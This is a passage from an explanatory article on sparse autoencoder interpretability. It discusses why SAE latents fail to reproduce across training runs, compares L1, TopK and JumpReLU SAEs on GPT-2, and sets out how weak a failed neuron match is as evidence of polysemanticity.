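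If Peng and colleagues are right, an unmatched latent may represent a feature near the limit of what the SAE has room for. A small dictionary contains mostly common features that any run would find, while a larger one also has room for some, but not all, of the many rare features of similar value. Their results don't prove this, because about 30 percent of the smaller SAEs' latents did not persist, and the theory does not identify which of those were real features.

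Another reply is that the mismatch comes from the type of SAE. The Llama and Pythia experiments used TopK SAEs, which set all but the $k$ largest latents to zero on each input. Paulo and Belrose themselves found that older SAEs, which instead penalize total activation (an L1 penalty), agreed better across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on one layer of GPT-2, using SAEs with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 percent. A match required only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

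| SAE type | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 SAEs are far more stable, but with about 60 active latents they leave 50% more variance unexplained than TopK does. They may look reliable partly because they leave out features that are hard to identify. But this can't be the whole explanation, because JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, explains as much variance as the last TopK SAE but has a third as many unstable latents. Every row uses the same network, so a good part of what fails to match depends on the method used to find features.

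Short training also explains some of the failures. In the main TopK setup, the share of unstable features fell as training went on but levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

#### What the unstable latents represent

Gerasimov and colleagues also found evidence for the kind of ambiguity in the rotated example. The unstable latents' decoder vectors differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same space. The SAEs seem to learn different axes within the same region of activation space.

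To test whether this could cause instability, the researchers built synthetic data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in the same two-dimensional plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though those features were just as real. Crowding into a small space is therefore enough to cause instability, but the experiment does not show that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

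In GPT-2, the unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 percent of those for stable latents. The stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related words. Far more of them had perfect interpretability scores, and switching them off damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off the unstable ones.

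A filter that kept only stable latents would therefore be useful, but it wouldn't mainly separate monosemantic latents from polysemantic ones. A latent that fires on a single word fragment is trivial but monosemantic. Interpretability scores don't settle the question either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the latents could still score highly even though few were stable.

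### Weak evidence from a failed match

In the earlier example, 2 percent of 900 polysemantic neurons and 60 percent of 100 monosemantic ones match. A match lowers the probability that a neuron is polysemantic from 90 to 23 percent, while a failed match raises it only to 96 percent. If the network had 500 neurons of each kind and the same match rates, 29 percent of the unmatched neurons would be monosemantic.

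With strict filters, failing to match is even weaker evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. About 1.3 percent of GPT-2 medium's neurons are universal. If all of these were monosemantic and 90 percent of the whole network were polysemantic, 91 percent of the neurons that fail the filter would be polysemantic, barely more than in the network as a whole.

A second test could recover some of the single-meaning neurons that fail to match. A researcher could predict each unmatched neuron's activity from a small group of neurons in the other network, as Li and colleagues did, or from a small group of latents, and then check what each member of the group responds to. If the members respond to swimmers, runners and tennis players, the unmatched neuron probably represents athletes, but if they respond to French text and Go code, it is polysemantic. The second network narrows down which meanings to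 compare, but the researcher still has to judge whether they are related.
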